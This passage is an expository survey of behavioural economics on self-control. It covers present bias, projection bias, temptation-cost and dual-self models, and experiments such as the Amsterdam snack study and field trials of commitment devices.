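When a naive person says on Sunday that he will run on Monday, he sincerely wants to run but wrongly predicts that he will. His plan is good evidence of his long-run preference because he hasn't adjusted it to allow for lapses. For the same reason, it is a poor forecast, overstating how often he will run.

A sophisticated person's forecast is accurate but may not show what she would like to do. She may predict that she will be in bed at six and still wish that she would go running. Researchers therefore need to ask separately what people expect to do and what they would choose for themselves now. A fully naive person will give the same answer to both questions.

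Sophisticated people's choices can mislead observers too. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a man has to write a paper over a weekend. The paper will be worth 12 if he writes it on Friday evening and 18 if he writes it on Saturday or Sunday. Writing it means missing a basketball game worth 3 on Friday, college football worth 8 on Saturday or professional football worth 13 on Sunday. A time-consistent person writes it on Saturday. On Friday, a sophisticated person with a β of ½ would also prefer to write it on Saturday, but he foresees that he would then put it off until Sunday, so he writes a worse paper on Friday. An observer who took his choice at face value would wrongly conclude that he cared little about the quality of the paper, or a great deal about college football.

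People who never try to bind themselves are harder still to interpret. They may be content with what they do, or they may not expect to lapse. Suppose the man with the morning run has a β of 0.83, as Augenblick and Rabin estimated, but believes it is 0.97. He will skip any run that takes more than about 6.6 units of effort, but expects to skip only those that take more than about 7.8. For any run in between, he will plan to go, see no need for a commitment device, and then skip it. If most people are like him, few will pay for commitment even though many regularly fail to do what they planned. Those who do pay are disproportionately people who expect to lapse, but if they underestimate how badly, they may choose a penalty too small to keep them to their plans.

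Choices can sometimes reveal naivety even when no commitment device is offered. Suppose someone must do a job on one of three days, with any pay coming later. On Monday the job takes no effort and pays 1, on Tuesday it takes 5 units of effort and pays 8, and on Wednesday it takes 1 unit of effort and pays nothing. O'Donoghue and Rabin use this schedule to show that a naive person with a β of ½ will pass up Monday because he intends to work on Tuesday, find on Tuesday that the effort is too much, and end up working on Wednesday for nothing. No time-consistent person would do this, however impatient, because working on Monday takes less effort and pays more than working on Wednesday. But someone whose child fell ill on Tuesday might also end up working on Wednesday, so outside a laboratory an observer would need to know why the plan failed.

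## Mispredicting what one will want: hot and cold states

New gym members might stop going because of present bias, or because they wrongly predicted how much they would enjoy exercise. People often join when they feel keen on exercise, and *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) suggests that some of them expect to stay that keen. When the enthusiasm fades, they stay at home, even if they give no extra weight to the present. Loewenstein and colleagues don't think this explains everything in the health-club data. Mispredicted enjoyment can't account for the months that members took to cancel, which naive present bias can.

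George Loewenstein, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already described a version of this mistake. People are in a hot state when hunger, craving, fear, sexual arousal or a similar drive strongly affects them, and in a cold state otherwise. The hot-cold empathy gap is the difficulty people in one state have imagining what they will want or do in the other. Loewenstein compares it to the difficulty of understanding another person's feelings.

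Calm people underestimate how strong a coming urge will be, and aroused people overestimate how long their present one will last. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) give everyday examples of both in *Predicting Hunger*. After an enormous dinner, a man says he won't want breakfast, but he eats it as usual the next morning. A very hungry man orders more than he can finish. Read and van Leeuwen suspect that the second error also causes some marriages to fail, because two people in love can't picture life together once the passion has cooled.

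### The projection-bias model

Loewenstein and colleagues expressed the idea as a formula. Let u(c, s) be the enjoyment a person gets from consuming c in state s, where the state might be how hungry or how addicted they are. Someone who is now in state s, and is trying to predict their enjoyment in a future state s′, arrives at

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s′) + α × u(c, s).

The number α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. A person with an α of 0 predicts their future tastes correctly, while a person with an α of 1 expects no change.

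Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to a woman when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and her α is 0.5. Just after lunch, she considers a bar to eat at five o'clock, when she will be hungry. She predicts that it will be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which is 4 too low. At five o'clock, now hungry, she considers a bar to eat after tomorrow's lunch. She predicts 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, which is 4 too high. In both cases she knows which way her appetite will change but underestimates the size of the change.

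The formula is deliberately simple. It gives a person the same α for every kind of change, which implies that someone who has never taken cocaine can predict an addict's desires as well as their own thirst. It also assumes that hungry and full people are equally bad at imagining each other's state. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge both problems and offer a more general version elsewhere.

### Snacks in Amsterdam

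Read and van Leeuwen tested both directions on 200 people who worked in banks, insurance companies, a hospital, a university and shops in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack to receive a week later. The healthy choices were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. Half would get their snack just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. Read and van Leeuwen also varied the time of day at which they asked, so that some people chose when full and others when hungry. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

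| | Will be hungry when the snack comes | Will be full when the snack comes |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when asked | 78% | 42% |
| Full when asked | 56% | 26% |

(One of their own tables implies 44% instead of 42%.)

Among workers who would be hungry at snack time, the share choosing an unhealthy snack was 22 percentage points lower if they had just had lunch when they chose. Among workers who would be full at snack time, the share was 16 points higher if they were hungry when they chose. Both hungry and full workers still made some allowance for how their appetite would change.

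Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the 78% and the 26% as what people really want when hungry and when full, because those groups were in the same state when they chose as in the situation they were choosing for. People who had just eaten covered 30 points of the 52-point gap when they chose for a hungry afternoon, and hungry people covered 36 when they chose for after lunch. If these percentages measured utility, which they do only crudely, α would be about 0.4 for the full workers and 0.3 for the hungry ones. Read and van Leeuwen concluded that the errors in the two directions were about equally large.

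The answers in the table depended on whether the person had just had lunch. Present bias can't explain this, because every snack was a week away, so β couldn't have affected the ranking.

The second half of the experiment did reveal present bias. A week later, Read and van Leeuwen came back at the promised time and let everybody choose again, without mentioning the first choice. Of those who had asked for fruit, 82% switched to an unhealthy snack if they were now hungry, and 62–69% did so even if they had just eaten. Almost nobody switched the other way. The clearest evidence comes from people who had just had lunch on both occasions. They faced no empathy gap, because they could tell what they would want next week from what they wanted now. Even so, the proportion choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to about 70%, an increase twice as large as the biggest difference appetite had made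 a week earlier. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they demand more self-control of their future selves than of their present ones.

### Other ways to tell the two errors apart

People can be fully aware of their present bias and still have it. In the projection-bias model, by contrast, a person's true tastes never conflict over time, and plans fail only because of wrong predictions. Nobody can knowingly hold a wrong prediction, so people with projection bias expect to follow their plans and see no reason to bind themselves. Loewenstein and colleagues add that people may still recognise the tendency in general. The advice never to shop on an empty stomach presumably comes from people who have noticed it, though a hungry shopper may forget to apply it.

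The errors also differ in direction, since present bias favours whatever is immediate and projection bias favours whatever suits the person's current state. Suppose someone plans how much to save, and her income then grows. She gets used to spending more, and if she fails to foresee this, she will save less than she planned. Naive present bias would have the same effect. But if her wealth is falling, projection bias makes her save more than she planned, because she underestimates how well she will get used to spending less, while present bias still makes her save less than she planned. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two by following the same people through good and bad years, without asking them to predict anything.

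### Buying for today's weather

In the model, people with projection bias who shop often will also buy too many durable goods on the whole, even though they are as likely to undervalue a good as to overvalue it on any single day. Suppose a tent will last for 100 days, is worth 1 unit of enjoyment on an average day and costs the equivalent of 120 units, so it isn't worth buying. On a sunny Saturday, a day with the tent would be worth 2 units, and a shopper with an α of 0.5 expects each future day to be worth 1.5. He therefore values the tent at 150 units and buys it. On a miserable day, he would undervalue the tent and leave it in the shop, but he could always come back, whereas a purchase is harder to undo.

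Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this mistake in mail orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that a customer is 3.95% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day of the order. Returns are better evidence than orders because a cold snap might remind someone that his coat is worn out and so give him a good reason to order a new one, but that wouldn't explain why he sends it back. The effect is small for such a large drop in temperature, though many people who regret a coat probably keep it anyway.

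Cars are a bigger purchase, so buyers have more reason to think carefully. In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that the weather on the day strongly affects whether people buy convertibles and four-wheel-drives. A convertible is easier to try out on a warm day, but cloud cover, which doesn't prevent a test drive, also had a large effect. The weather also influenced people who had owned a convertible before and so had less to learn from a test drive. Busse and colleagues considered several such rational explanations and concluded that none could fully account for the results.

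They are less sure of the psychological mechanism. It could be projection bias, or it could be salience, meaning that sunshine draws a buyer's attention to the folding roof and away from the price or the boot space. In the case of salience, a buyer might correctly predict how much he will enjoy driving with the roof down but give that enjoyment too much weight. Under either mechanism, his choice in the showroom is a poor guide to what he wants over the life of the car.

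### Cravings

Even smokers, who have plenty of experience of craving, can mispredict how it will affect them. *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2008) divided 98 smokers into three groups. One group predicted, while craving a cigarette, how they would feel in a second session in which they would crave one again. Another made the same predictions when their craving was low, and the third served as a comparison. The low-craving group underestimated how much they would value smoking in the second session, and the craving group didn't. *Hot-cold empathy gap*, an online reference entry, suggests that this could explain why people who are trying to quit put themselves in risky situations, such as going out for a drink. The study is small, but the comparison is a good one because both groups were predicting the same thing and differed only in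 how they felt at the time.

An experiment with heroin addicts by Giordano and colleagues (2001) supports the same conclusion. Loewenstein and colleagues describe how the addicts came to a clinic for a dose of buprenorphine, a substitute drug, and chose between an extra dose and extra cash, to be received at a visit five days later. Half chose just before that day's dose and half just after. Those who chose before valued the extra dose almost twice as highly as those who chose after. Both groups were choosing for the same visit, so at least one of them must have been wrong on average about what the extra dose would be worth, though the results don't show which.

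Surveys of American high school students, which Loewenstein and colleagues also cite, show a similar error over five years. Of the students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, only 15% thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Of those who smoked more than a packet a day, 68% expected to be smoking, and 80% still smoked at least half a packet. Projection bias could explain why occasional smokers underestimate addiction. But the heavy smokers, who were already addicted, were also too optimistic, so Loewenstein and colleagues allow that overconfidence about self-control may explain part of the error in both groups.

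### Where the evidence is weaker

Loewenstein and colleagues write that virtually all the evidence they know of on mispredicted tastes fits projection bias. The one possible exception they give is noise. People expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated, so they get even the direction of the change wrong.

Read and van Leeuwen mention findings that are harder to reconcile with the model. Kahneman and Snell found that people greatly overestimate how quickly they will tire of the same music or food. Read and Loewenstein found that people choosing several snacks in advance expect to want more variety than they do when the time comes. A person with projection bias should make the opposite mistake and underestimate how tired she will be of a song she now enjoys after hearing it every day, just as Loewenstein and colleagues suppose that holidaymakers overestimate how much they will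 enjoy their ninth day on the beach. People may have theories about boredom that exaggerate how quickly it sets in. The model therefore seems safer for hunger and craving, where experimenters have compared people in different states, than as a general law about changing tastes.

A drive such as hunger may change a person's patience as well as their tastes. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment in which some people fasted for ten hours and others had eaten within the past two. They then chose between a reward now and a larger one later, and hunger affected their decisions about other things as well as food. If hunger makes people less patient, a snack bought on an empty stomach may reflect a change in both tastes and discounting. Projection bias is easy to distinguish from present bias only when none of the options is immediate, as when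 the Amsterdam workers chose a snack a week ahead.

Experience doesn't reliably correct the error. The office workers misjudged hunger even though most people have felt it every day of their lives. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2003) tested learning more directly, using the fact that people value an object more once they own it. In their experiment, buyers' agents made offers to the owners of an object. The agents at first offered too little because they underestimated how attached the owners were. After five rounds with feedback, their offers had risen close to the most profitable level. When the experimenters substituted a different object of similar value, the agents started too low again, because they had learned the right price for the first object but not why their first offers had failed.

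### When the calm plan is the mistaken one

Projection bias makes it risky to call the later choice a lapse, because the earlier choice may have depended on a wrong prediction of how the later moment would feel. For example, suppose the woman with the chocolate bar gets 10 units of enjoyment from eating it when she is hungry and 8 units of harm later, from weight gain and a spoiled dinner. Her β is 0.7, and she knows it.

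Eating the bar at five o'clock is the right choice by her long-run standards, because the enjoyment of 10 exceeds the later harm of 8. After lunch, however, she expects to enjoy it by only 6, so eating it seems worth 6 − 8 = −2. She also expects to eat it anyway, because by five o'clock the later harm will count for only 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. She thinks she is foreseeing a lapse, and she would give up as much as 1.4 units of enjoyment now to have somebody lock the snack cupboard. If she does, she loses both that enjoyment and a treat that was worth having.

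If the later cost is 12, eating the bar is a mistake (10 − 12 = −2). She will still eat it at five o'clock, because she then weighs the cost at only 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, less than her enjoyment of 10. But after lunch she predicts an enjoyment of only 6, so she expects to refuse the bar and sees no need for a lock.

With these numbers, she will pay for a lock only if the later cost is between 6 and about 8.6, but a lock will help her only if the cost is between 10 and about 14.3. Every lock she buys is therefore a mistake, and she turns down every lock that would help her. If her error is smaller, with an α of 0.2, she will predict an enjoyment of 8.4 and pay for a lock when the cost is between 8.4 and 12. The lock will then help her only if the cost is above 10, which is slightly more than half of that range. In all of these cases, she buys the lock for self-control, so asking about her motive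 wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Rachel, who signed a contract before her run because she had forgotten how much running hurts, may have made a similar error, as may many smokers. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when a smoker's craving is low, he underestimates his future craving and makes painful attempts to quit that fail when it returns. When his craving is high, he overestimates his future craving and may be discouraged from trying at all. Quitting may still be the right goal, but a smoker who sets himself a quit date and a penalty while his craving is low is probably underestimating how painful the plan will be.

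The stakes are highest when an earlier decision binds someone who is ill. Living wills let healthy people decide which treatment they will receive if they can no longer choose for themselves. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey by Slevin and colleagues (1988), which asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer. Only 10% of healthy people said they would, compared with 42% of cancer patients. The two groups were different people, and may have differed in age or other ways besides illness.

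A study of people waiting for kidney transplants avoids that problem because it followed the same individuals. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel (2001) asked them to predict their quality of life in a year with and without a transplant. Quality of life turned out better than predicted for those who didn't get one and worse than predicted for those who did. A person who refuses treatment in advance because life with an illness seems unbearable may be making the same error.

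The patient's own view isn't necessarily stable either. Among 168 cancer patients receiving end-of-life care, the will to live, measured on a 100-point scale, fluctuated by an average of 30% over twelve hours and by more than 60% over a month. *The Push and Pull of Temptation* reports three studies in which temptation prompted calm people to think in ways that supported self-control, but led the same mental processes to support giving in when people were aroused. The aroused person knows more about how the urge feels, but may also be busy finding reasons to satisfy it. A judgement isn't necessarily better informed because it came first or came from someone calm, though whose judgement should prevail is a separate dispute.

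A binding commitment also resembles the tent. Someone can decline to sign on any number of ordinary days and then sign on the one day when their resolve is unusually strong, so the contract reflects their most determined day rather than a typical one. Many American laws let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days, and Loewenstein and colleagues see these cooling-off periods as a remedy for projection bias. A similar rule for commitments would ask people to confirm them later, in a different mood. Suppose someone resolves after lunch to skip an afternoon snack, and confirms the resolution a few days later at five o'clock, when the snack is still a week away. That is better evidence of what they want than a resolution made only on a full stomach. Because the snack is not immediate on either occasion, present bias couldn't overturn the plan, but the person might discover that they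 had misjudged their hunger.

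## Temptation costs and dual-self models as rivals to present bias

A sophisticated person with present bias has no use for a lock on the snack cupboard if she knows she will leave the chocolate alone. But someone with a box of chocolates on her desk may want a colleague to take it away even though she is sure she won't eat any, because refusing them all afternoon is tiring. Several economists have built models around this effort of resisting temptation, which the β–δ model leaves out.

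In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) describe a woman deciding what to eat for lunch. In the morning she isn't hungry and prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but at lunchtime she craves the hamburger. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go somewhere that serves both and resist. To distinguish these options, Gul and Pesendorfer study her preferences between menus instead of dishes. If we call the dishes salad and burger, the possible menus are salad only, burger only, or both.

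Someone who never feels tempted judges a menu by its best dish, so she is indifferent between the salad-only menu and the menu with both. Someone who expects to give in is indifferent between the menu with both and the burger-only menu, since she will eat the burger either way. Someone else might rank the menu with both strictly between the other two, below the salad-only menu because the burger will bother her and above the burger-only menu because she expects to eat the salad.

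### What a menu is worth

In the model, every dish has two numbers. The first, u, is how good the dish is when nothing else is available, and Gul and Pesendorfer call it the commitment ranking. The second, v, is the strength of the urge to eat it, which they call the temptation ranking. Then

value of a menu = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y).

She eats the dish x that makes u + v largest. The most tempting dish on the menu is the dish y that makes v largest, which may be a different dish. Eating x gives her u(x) minus the temptation cost, v(y) − v(x), which is zero if she eats the most tempting dish.

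Suppose the salad has a u of 8 and a v of 0, and the burger has a u of 5. The salad-only menu is then worth 8 and the burger-only menu 5. The value of the menu with both depends on how tempting the burger is.

| Burger's v | u + v for salad | u + v for burger | She eats | Menu is worth | Removing the burger is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | Salad | 8 − 2 = 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | Burger | 9 − 4 = 5 | 3 |

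When the burger's v is 4, she loses 3 because she eats a worse lunch, and a sophisticated person with present bias would also give something up to avoid that. When its v is 2, she eats the salad whether or not the burger is there, but she would still give up as much as 2 units to remove it from the menu. Someone who saw her order salad every day would probably conclude that the burger made no difference to her.

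In this model her lunch orders reveal only u + v. If the burger's v is 4, an observer who treats her orders as her preferences will conclude that she likes the burger better, although she would choose the salad-only restaurant every morning. Her choices between single-dish menus, by contrast, reveal u, and the fall in a menu's value as the uneaten dish becomes more tempting reveals v. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, for nearly anyone who sometimes resists temptation, choices between menus determine u and v except for their zero points and a shared unit.

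### Set betweenness

Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from four axioms about how a person ranks menus. Three come from the standard theory of choice under risk: she can rank all menus consistently, tiny changes to a menu never make its value jump, and mixing two menus with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers. The fourth, set betweenness, is new. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. Her rankings satisfy all four axioms exactly when the formula reproduces those rankings for some u and v.

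Set betweenness follows from assuming that a dish she doesn't eat can never improve her lunch and that only the most tempting dish bothers her. Whatever she eats from the combined menu is also on A or B, where she would enjoy it at least as much because there are fewer temptations. The combined menu therefore can't be better than both. The most tempting dish is also on A or B, and on that menu she would face the same temptation with fewer dishes to choose from, so the combined menu can't be worse than both.

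Both assumptions can fail, as Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge. A long list of desserts may be harder to refuse than one cake, or the strength of a temptation may vary from day to day. Someone might also prefer the burger-only menu to the menu with both, because she would feel guilty ordering a burger when she could have had a salad. And the axiom rules out preferring a larger menu to either of its parts, though people often do when they don't yet know what they will want.

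### A planner who pays for restraint

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin had earlier described a person as a far-sighted planner who has to manage a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. They applied the idea only to saving, but Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, turned it into a general model in which a patient long-run self shares a body with a succession of short-run selves. All the selves enjoy the same things in the present, but only the long-run self also cares about the future.

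In each period, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self wants, but it lowers utility for both selves. The short-run self then does whatever it now wants. The long-run self can often limit tomorrow's options in advance with little self-control, because the short-run self doesn't care which options will be available tomorrow. For example, if a person keeps her wealth in the bank and withdraws spending money before the moment of temptation, she saves as much as she would with no self-control problem. But if she unexpectedly comes into a small amount of cash, she spends all of it.

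Fudenberg and Levine find the language of selves suggestive, but say the model could equally describe one person with two interacting subsystems. Mathematically, the contest between the selves reduces to choosing the actions that give the most enjoyment over time after subtracting the costs of self-control. The model produces the familiar reversal between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow, because only money available now takes effort to refuse. It also predicts that people will put off unpleasant tasks, so neither pattern can distinguish it from the β–δ model.

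The basic version of the model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. Fudenberg and Levine argue that the cost of self-control rises faster and faster as a person uses more of it. They rely on experiments by Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999) and Ward and Mann (2000), which suggest that people resist temptation less well when their minds are occupied.

Suppose the cost of control is half the square of total effort. Refusing the burger with a v of 2 takes 2 units of effort, so the cost of control is 2. Eating it would make her lunch worse by 3, so she refuses. The next day she is also trying to remember some figures for a meeting, which takes another 2 units of effort. Refusing the burger would now raise her total effort from 2 to 4 and the cost of control from 2 to 8. That increase of 6 is more than the 3 she would lose by having the worse lunch, so she eats the burger. If the cost of control had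 equalled total effort, refusing would have added 2 on either day and she would have had the salad both times.

Rising costs can also make her choice between two dishes depend on a third that she never orders. On a quiet day, the restaurant adds an ice-cream sundae with a u of 0 and a v of 4. Eating the salad now means resisting the sundae, which takes 4 units of effort and costs 8, so the salad is worth nothing to her. The burger is more tempting than the salad, so choosing it over the sundae takes only 2 units, which cost 2 and leave her with 5 − 2 = 3. She orders the burger, although she ordered the salad the day before. Fudenberg and Levine show in general that rising costs can violate the usual assumption that an unwanted option doesn't affect the choice between the others. Somebody inferring her preferences from her orders would have to know what else was on the menu and how busy she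 was.

Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found a technical weakness in the model. When the short-run self cares only about the current period, predictions depend too much on how the modeller divides up time, and inserting periods in which nothing happens can change them. They solved this by letting the short-run self look slightly ahead. To combine short periods with rising costs of self-control, they also added a mental resource whose level depends on how much self-control the person has used recently. This resembles a psychological theory that self-control tires with use, like a muscle. Psychologists now dispute how large that effect is, and whether it exists.

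### Lapses that are mistakes

In Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's (2004) model of addiction, a cue such as the smell of smoke can tip a person into a "hot mode", in which he takes the drug whatever his preferences are. The rest of the time he chooses sensibly and may avoid places where he would meet the cue. Unlike someone with a hot-cold empathy gap, he can predict his lapses accurately. Fudenberg and Levine point out that their own model would be close to this one if self-control were sometimes infinitely costly.

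A person who lapses at random can rank menus exactly as a person with temptation costs does. Suppose a woman values the salad at 8 and the burger at 5. On two days out of three a cue makes her eat the burger, and on the third she refuses it without effort. The menu with both dishes is then worth 8 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 = 6 to her. It is also worth 6 to a woman who eats the salad every day at a temptation cost of 2. Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman (2012) proved more generally that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a model in which people have no temptation costs but sometimes give in. To tell the two models apart, researchers have to find out what people expect to eat and what they actually eat.

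The table shows what each model predicts, assuming that β is fixed and that the person knows herself.

| Model | Pays to remove an option she is certain to refuse | Lapses more when her mind is occupied |
|---|---|---|
| β–δ | No | No |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | Yes | No |
| Fudenberg and Levine, with rising costs | Yes | Yes |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | No | Only if being busy makes cues more likely to work |

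### A story in an envelope

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested the first prediction on 120 people at New York University. Each wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope containing it in front of everybody, read some of it and looked surprised. The subjects then spent up to an hour watching a four-digit number that changed every second. They were asked to report the number at five unpredictable moments, for 2 dollars each. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

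Before the task, subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and the freedom to decide during the task. They also said how much money, or how many extra minutes of the task, they would give up to get a menu they preferred. Half the time, subjects received the third menu regardless of their ranking. Toussaert could therefore observe how people who had wanted no access to the story behaved when they were free to read it.

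Of the 120 subjects, 43 (36%) ranked the menu without the story first, the free choice second and guaranteed access last. Random ranking would produce this order about 8% of the time. Some of the 43 may have been nearly indifferent between menus, and Toussaert's stricter count, based on willingness to pay, leaves 28 people (23%). Only 3 subjects (2.5%) ranked the menus as a sophisticated person with present bias would, placing the free choice no higher than guaranteed access.

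The subjects with the middle ranking expected to resist. Only 1 of the 43 guessed that a person with the same ranking would read the story. Of the 27 who faced the choice, only 1 read the story, compared with 15 of the 60 other subjects who faced it. Random lapses would have to be very rare to fit these numbers. Willingness to pay is further evidence against random lapses, although the samples are small. Among subjects with this ranking, those who were curious about the story would pay 20 cents on average to have it removed, and the others 7 cents. Those who thought they might read it would pay no more than those who were confident they wouldn't.

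It is less clear what the temptation cost consisted of. Among subjects who couldn't access the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, against 32% of those who could. After Toussaert adjusted for the fact that people who wanted the story removed were more likely to have it removed, the gap was about 19 points and only marginally significant. Subjects with access also gave about 0.4 fewer correct answers, which cost them roughly 80 cents. That is far more than most would pay to have the story removed, so people who wanted it removed may simply have wanted to avoid losing money to a distraction. The story would then still harm people who chose not to read it, but by lowering their earnings rather than by putting them through an unpleasant struggle.

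The 2.5% figure is also weak evidence of how common present bias is. A naive person with present bias expects to resist without effort, so she would rank the menus like someone who isn't tempted at all. The whole experiment took place within two hours, which left participants little time to abandon their plans. Toussaert suggests that temptation costs may explain behaviour better in familiar settings with short delays, and present bias may explain it better where people face long delays and many distractions.

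### Other tests of menu choice

Daniel Houser and colleagues had people do a tedious counting task for two hours and surprised them from time to time with an offer to quit and surf the web for a fraction of their pay. Subjects could also choose to stop the offers. According to lecture slides by the economist Mark Dean, *Temptation and Self Control* (2017), about 40% of subjects preferred this commitment, and about 20% would pay for it. Some turned down an offer and still chose to commit, as Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts. But they might have committed because they feared giving in to a later offer, which present bias would also explain.

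Many people strictly prefer to keep their options open, which Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can't accommodate. *Temptation and Self Control* (2022), a later version of Dean's slides, describes an experiment he ran with John McNeill in which 124 people chose between contracts for doing sums. One contract paid 20 cents for 20 sums, another paid 40 cents for 50, and a third let them decide later which of the two to do. The third contract was the strict favourite of 35% of subjects, while only 6% preferred a contract with fewer options. Of those who preferred the flexible contract to the 50-sum one, 37% ended up doing 20 sums, compared with 9% of the others. In Toussaert's experiment too, 34% of subjects initially ranked the free choice above both alternatives, though the share fell by about half when she took willingness to pay into account.

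Zhang and Greiner (2020), in *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, tested whether people with inconsistent time preferences are the ones who want to bind themselves. They asked 87 people in Sydney how long they would wait for a larger payment, and identified those whose patience depended on how far away the choice was. They then offered each of these people a chance to fix a future choice that, by their own answers, they would otherwise reverse. A sophisticated person, who foresees the reversal, should always accept this offer if it is free, but only 16–31% did, and only 3–7% did at a price of 2 dollars. Neither measured inconsistency nor a test of working memory predicted who accepted. This counts against the usual practice of treating a commitment as a sign of present bias, though the payments were at least a week away and so not very tempting.

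The evidence for temptation costs therefore comes mainly from one well-designed laboratory experiment with small stakes. Toussaert also studied participants in a weight-loss challenge, who ranked lunch reimbursements that covered different ranges of food. Their rankings followed a similar pattern, and many wanted the unhealthy food excluded, but she couldn't observe what they ate.

### What a lapse means for welfare

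In the β–δ model, a lapse is what the present self wants, and economists disagree about how much that should count. In Strotz's version, a change is an unambiguous improvement only if it benefits every self, so removing an option can never be one. The woman in Gul and Pesendorfer's example has the same preferences in the morning and at lunchtime, and they include her temptations. Removing the burger therefore makes her better off, and there is no other self to make worse off.

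Gul and Pesendorfer note that when a person always gives in to temptation, their model has the same implications for behaviour as Strotz's. She avoids the same restaurants and orders the same burgers whether she is one tempted person or two selves in conflict. An economist who counts the removal of the burger as a gain is therefore relying on an interpretation that none of her choices could confirm or refute.

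For Fudenberg and Levine, self-control is a real cost to the long-run self. The woman who eats the burger on the day of her meeting is doing the best she can, and an adviser who persuaded her to resist it would make her bear a self-control cost of 6 units to save 3. Removing the burger would help her without any effort, and would help more on that day than on a quiet one (3 units instead of 2). In Bernheim and Rangel's model, by contrast, a purchase made in the hot mode is a mistake and is not evidence of what the buyer wants. An observer should ignore such purchases, but first has to know which ones a cue triggered.

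These differences affect policy. On any of these models, a ban on smoking in public places could help smokers who are trying to quit. Toussaert points out that if resisting temptation is unpleasant, the ban also helps former smokers who would never have relapsed, and that a count of failed attempts to quit would not include this benefit. A tax works mainly by changing what people buy, so it does little for people who already abstain or for someone in the hot mode, who buys whatever the price.

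The analysis so far treats the commitment ranking u as what the person really wants, but Gul and Pesendorfer's woman ranks the menus in the morning, when she isn't hungry. If she underestimates her lunchtime appetite, as the Amsterdam office workers did after eating, the mistake becomes part of u. She might also be unsure which dish is better for her. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2013) extends the model to a person who expects temptation and is also unsure what is normatively best. For such a person, taking the burger off the menu removes a temptation but may also remove the lunch she would have judged best.

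## What people do with commitment devices

In the β–δ model, only people who are at least partly aware of their present bias want commitment devices, and they should be willing to pay for them. The man who plans a morning run and then stays in bed would give up as much as 1.4 units of enjoyment to commit himself to running if he foresaw his lapses, and nothing if he were fully naive about them.

The device can be hard, like a fine, or soft, like a friend waiting on the corner whom he'd be embarrassed to let down. Either works if it makes staying in bed worse by more than 0.4 units that morning. Bryan and colleagues think soft commitments are more common than hard ones, but they found very little satisfactory theory to explain them. Soft commitments often fail. In a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007, 52% were confident of success and only 12% managed it. Hard commitments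 are more informative, because anyone who signs one accepts a penalty that an outsider can measure.

### Saving, smoking, typing and drinking

Four field experiments offered people a restriction that had little or no benefit except helping them stick to a plan. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 clients a savings account that stayed locked until they reached a date or savings amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010), the same bank offered smokers an account that paid no interest. Smokers deposited as much as they liked for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine, and if they failed, their money went to charity.

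The other two experiments concerned daily pay. Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan let data-entry workers set themselves a production target. As Laibson (2018) explains in the lecture slides *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, workers who reached their target earned the usual rate for each unit and those who fell short earned half, so setting a target could never raise anyone's pay. Frank Schilbach offered rickshaw cyclists in India a choice between a fixed payment and one that was higher if they passed an alcohol test.

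The table draws partly on *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018), which compares how many people signed up for commitment devices with how many then did what they had planned.

| Experiment | Signed up | Followed through | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues, saving | 28% | 50% made any deposit after the first | Balances up by 411 pesos (8 dollars) after a year |
| Giné and colleagues, smoking | 11% | 34% passed the test | About 3 percentage points more passed |
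| Kaur and colleagues, data entry | 35–36% | 97% reached their target | Output up by 2.3 percentage points |
| Schilbach, alcohol | 49% when free, 32% when costly | 63% passed the test | Less heavy drinking in the daytime |

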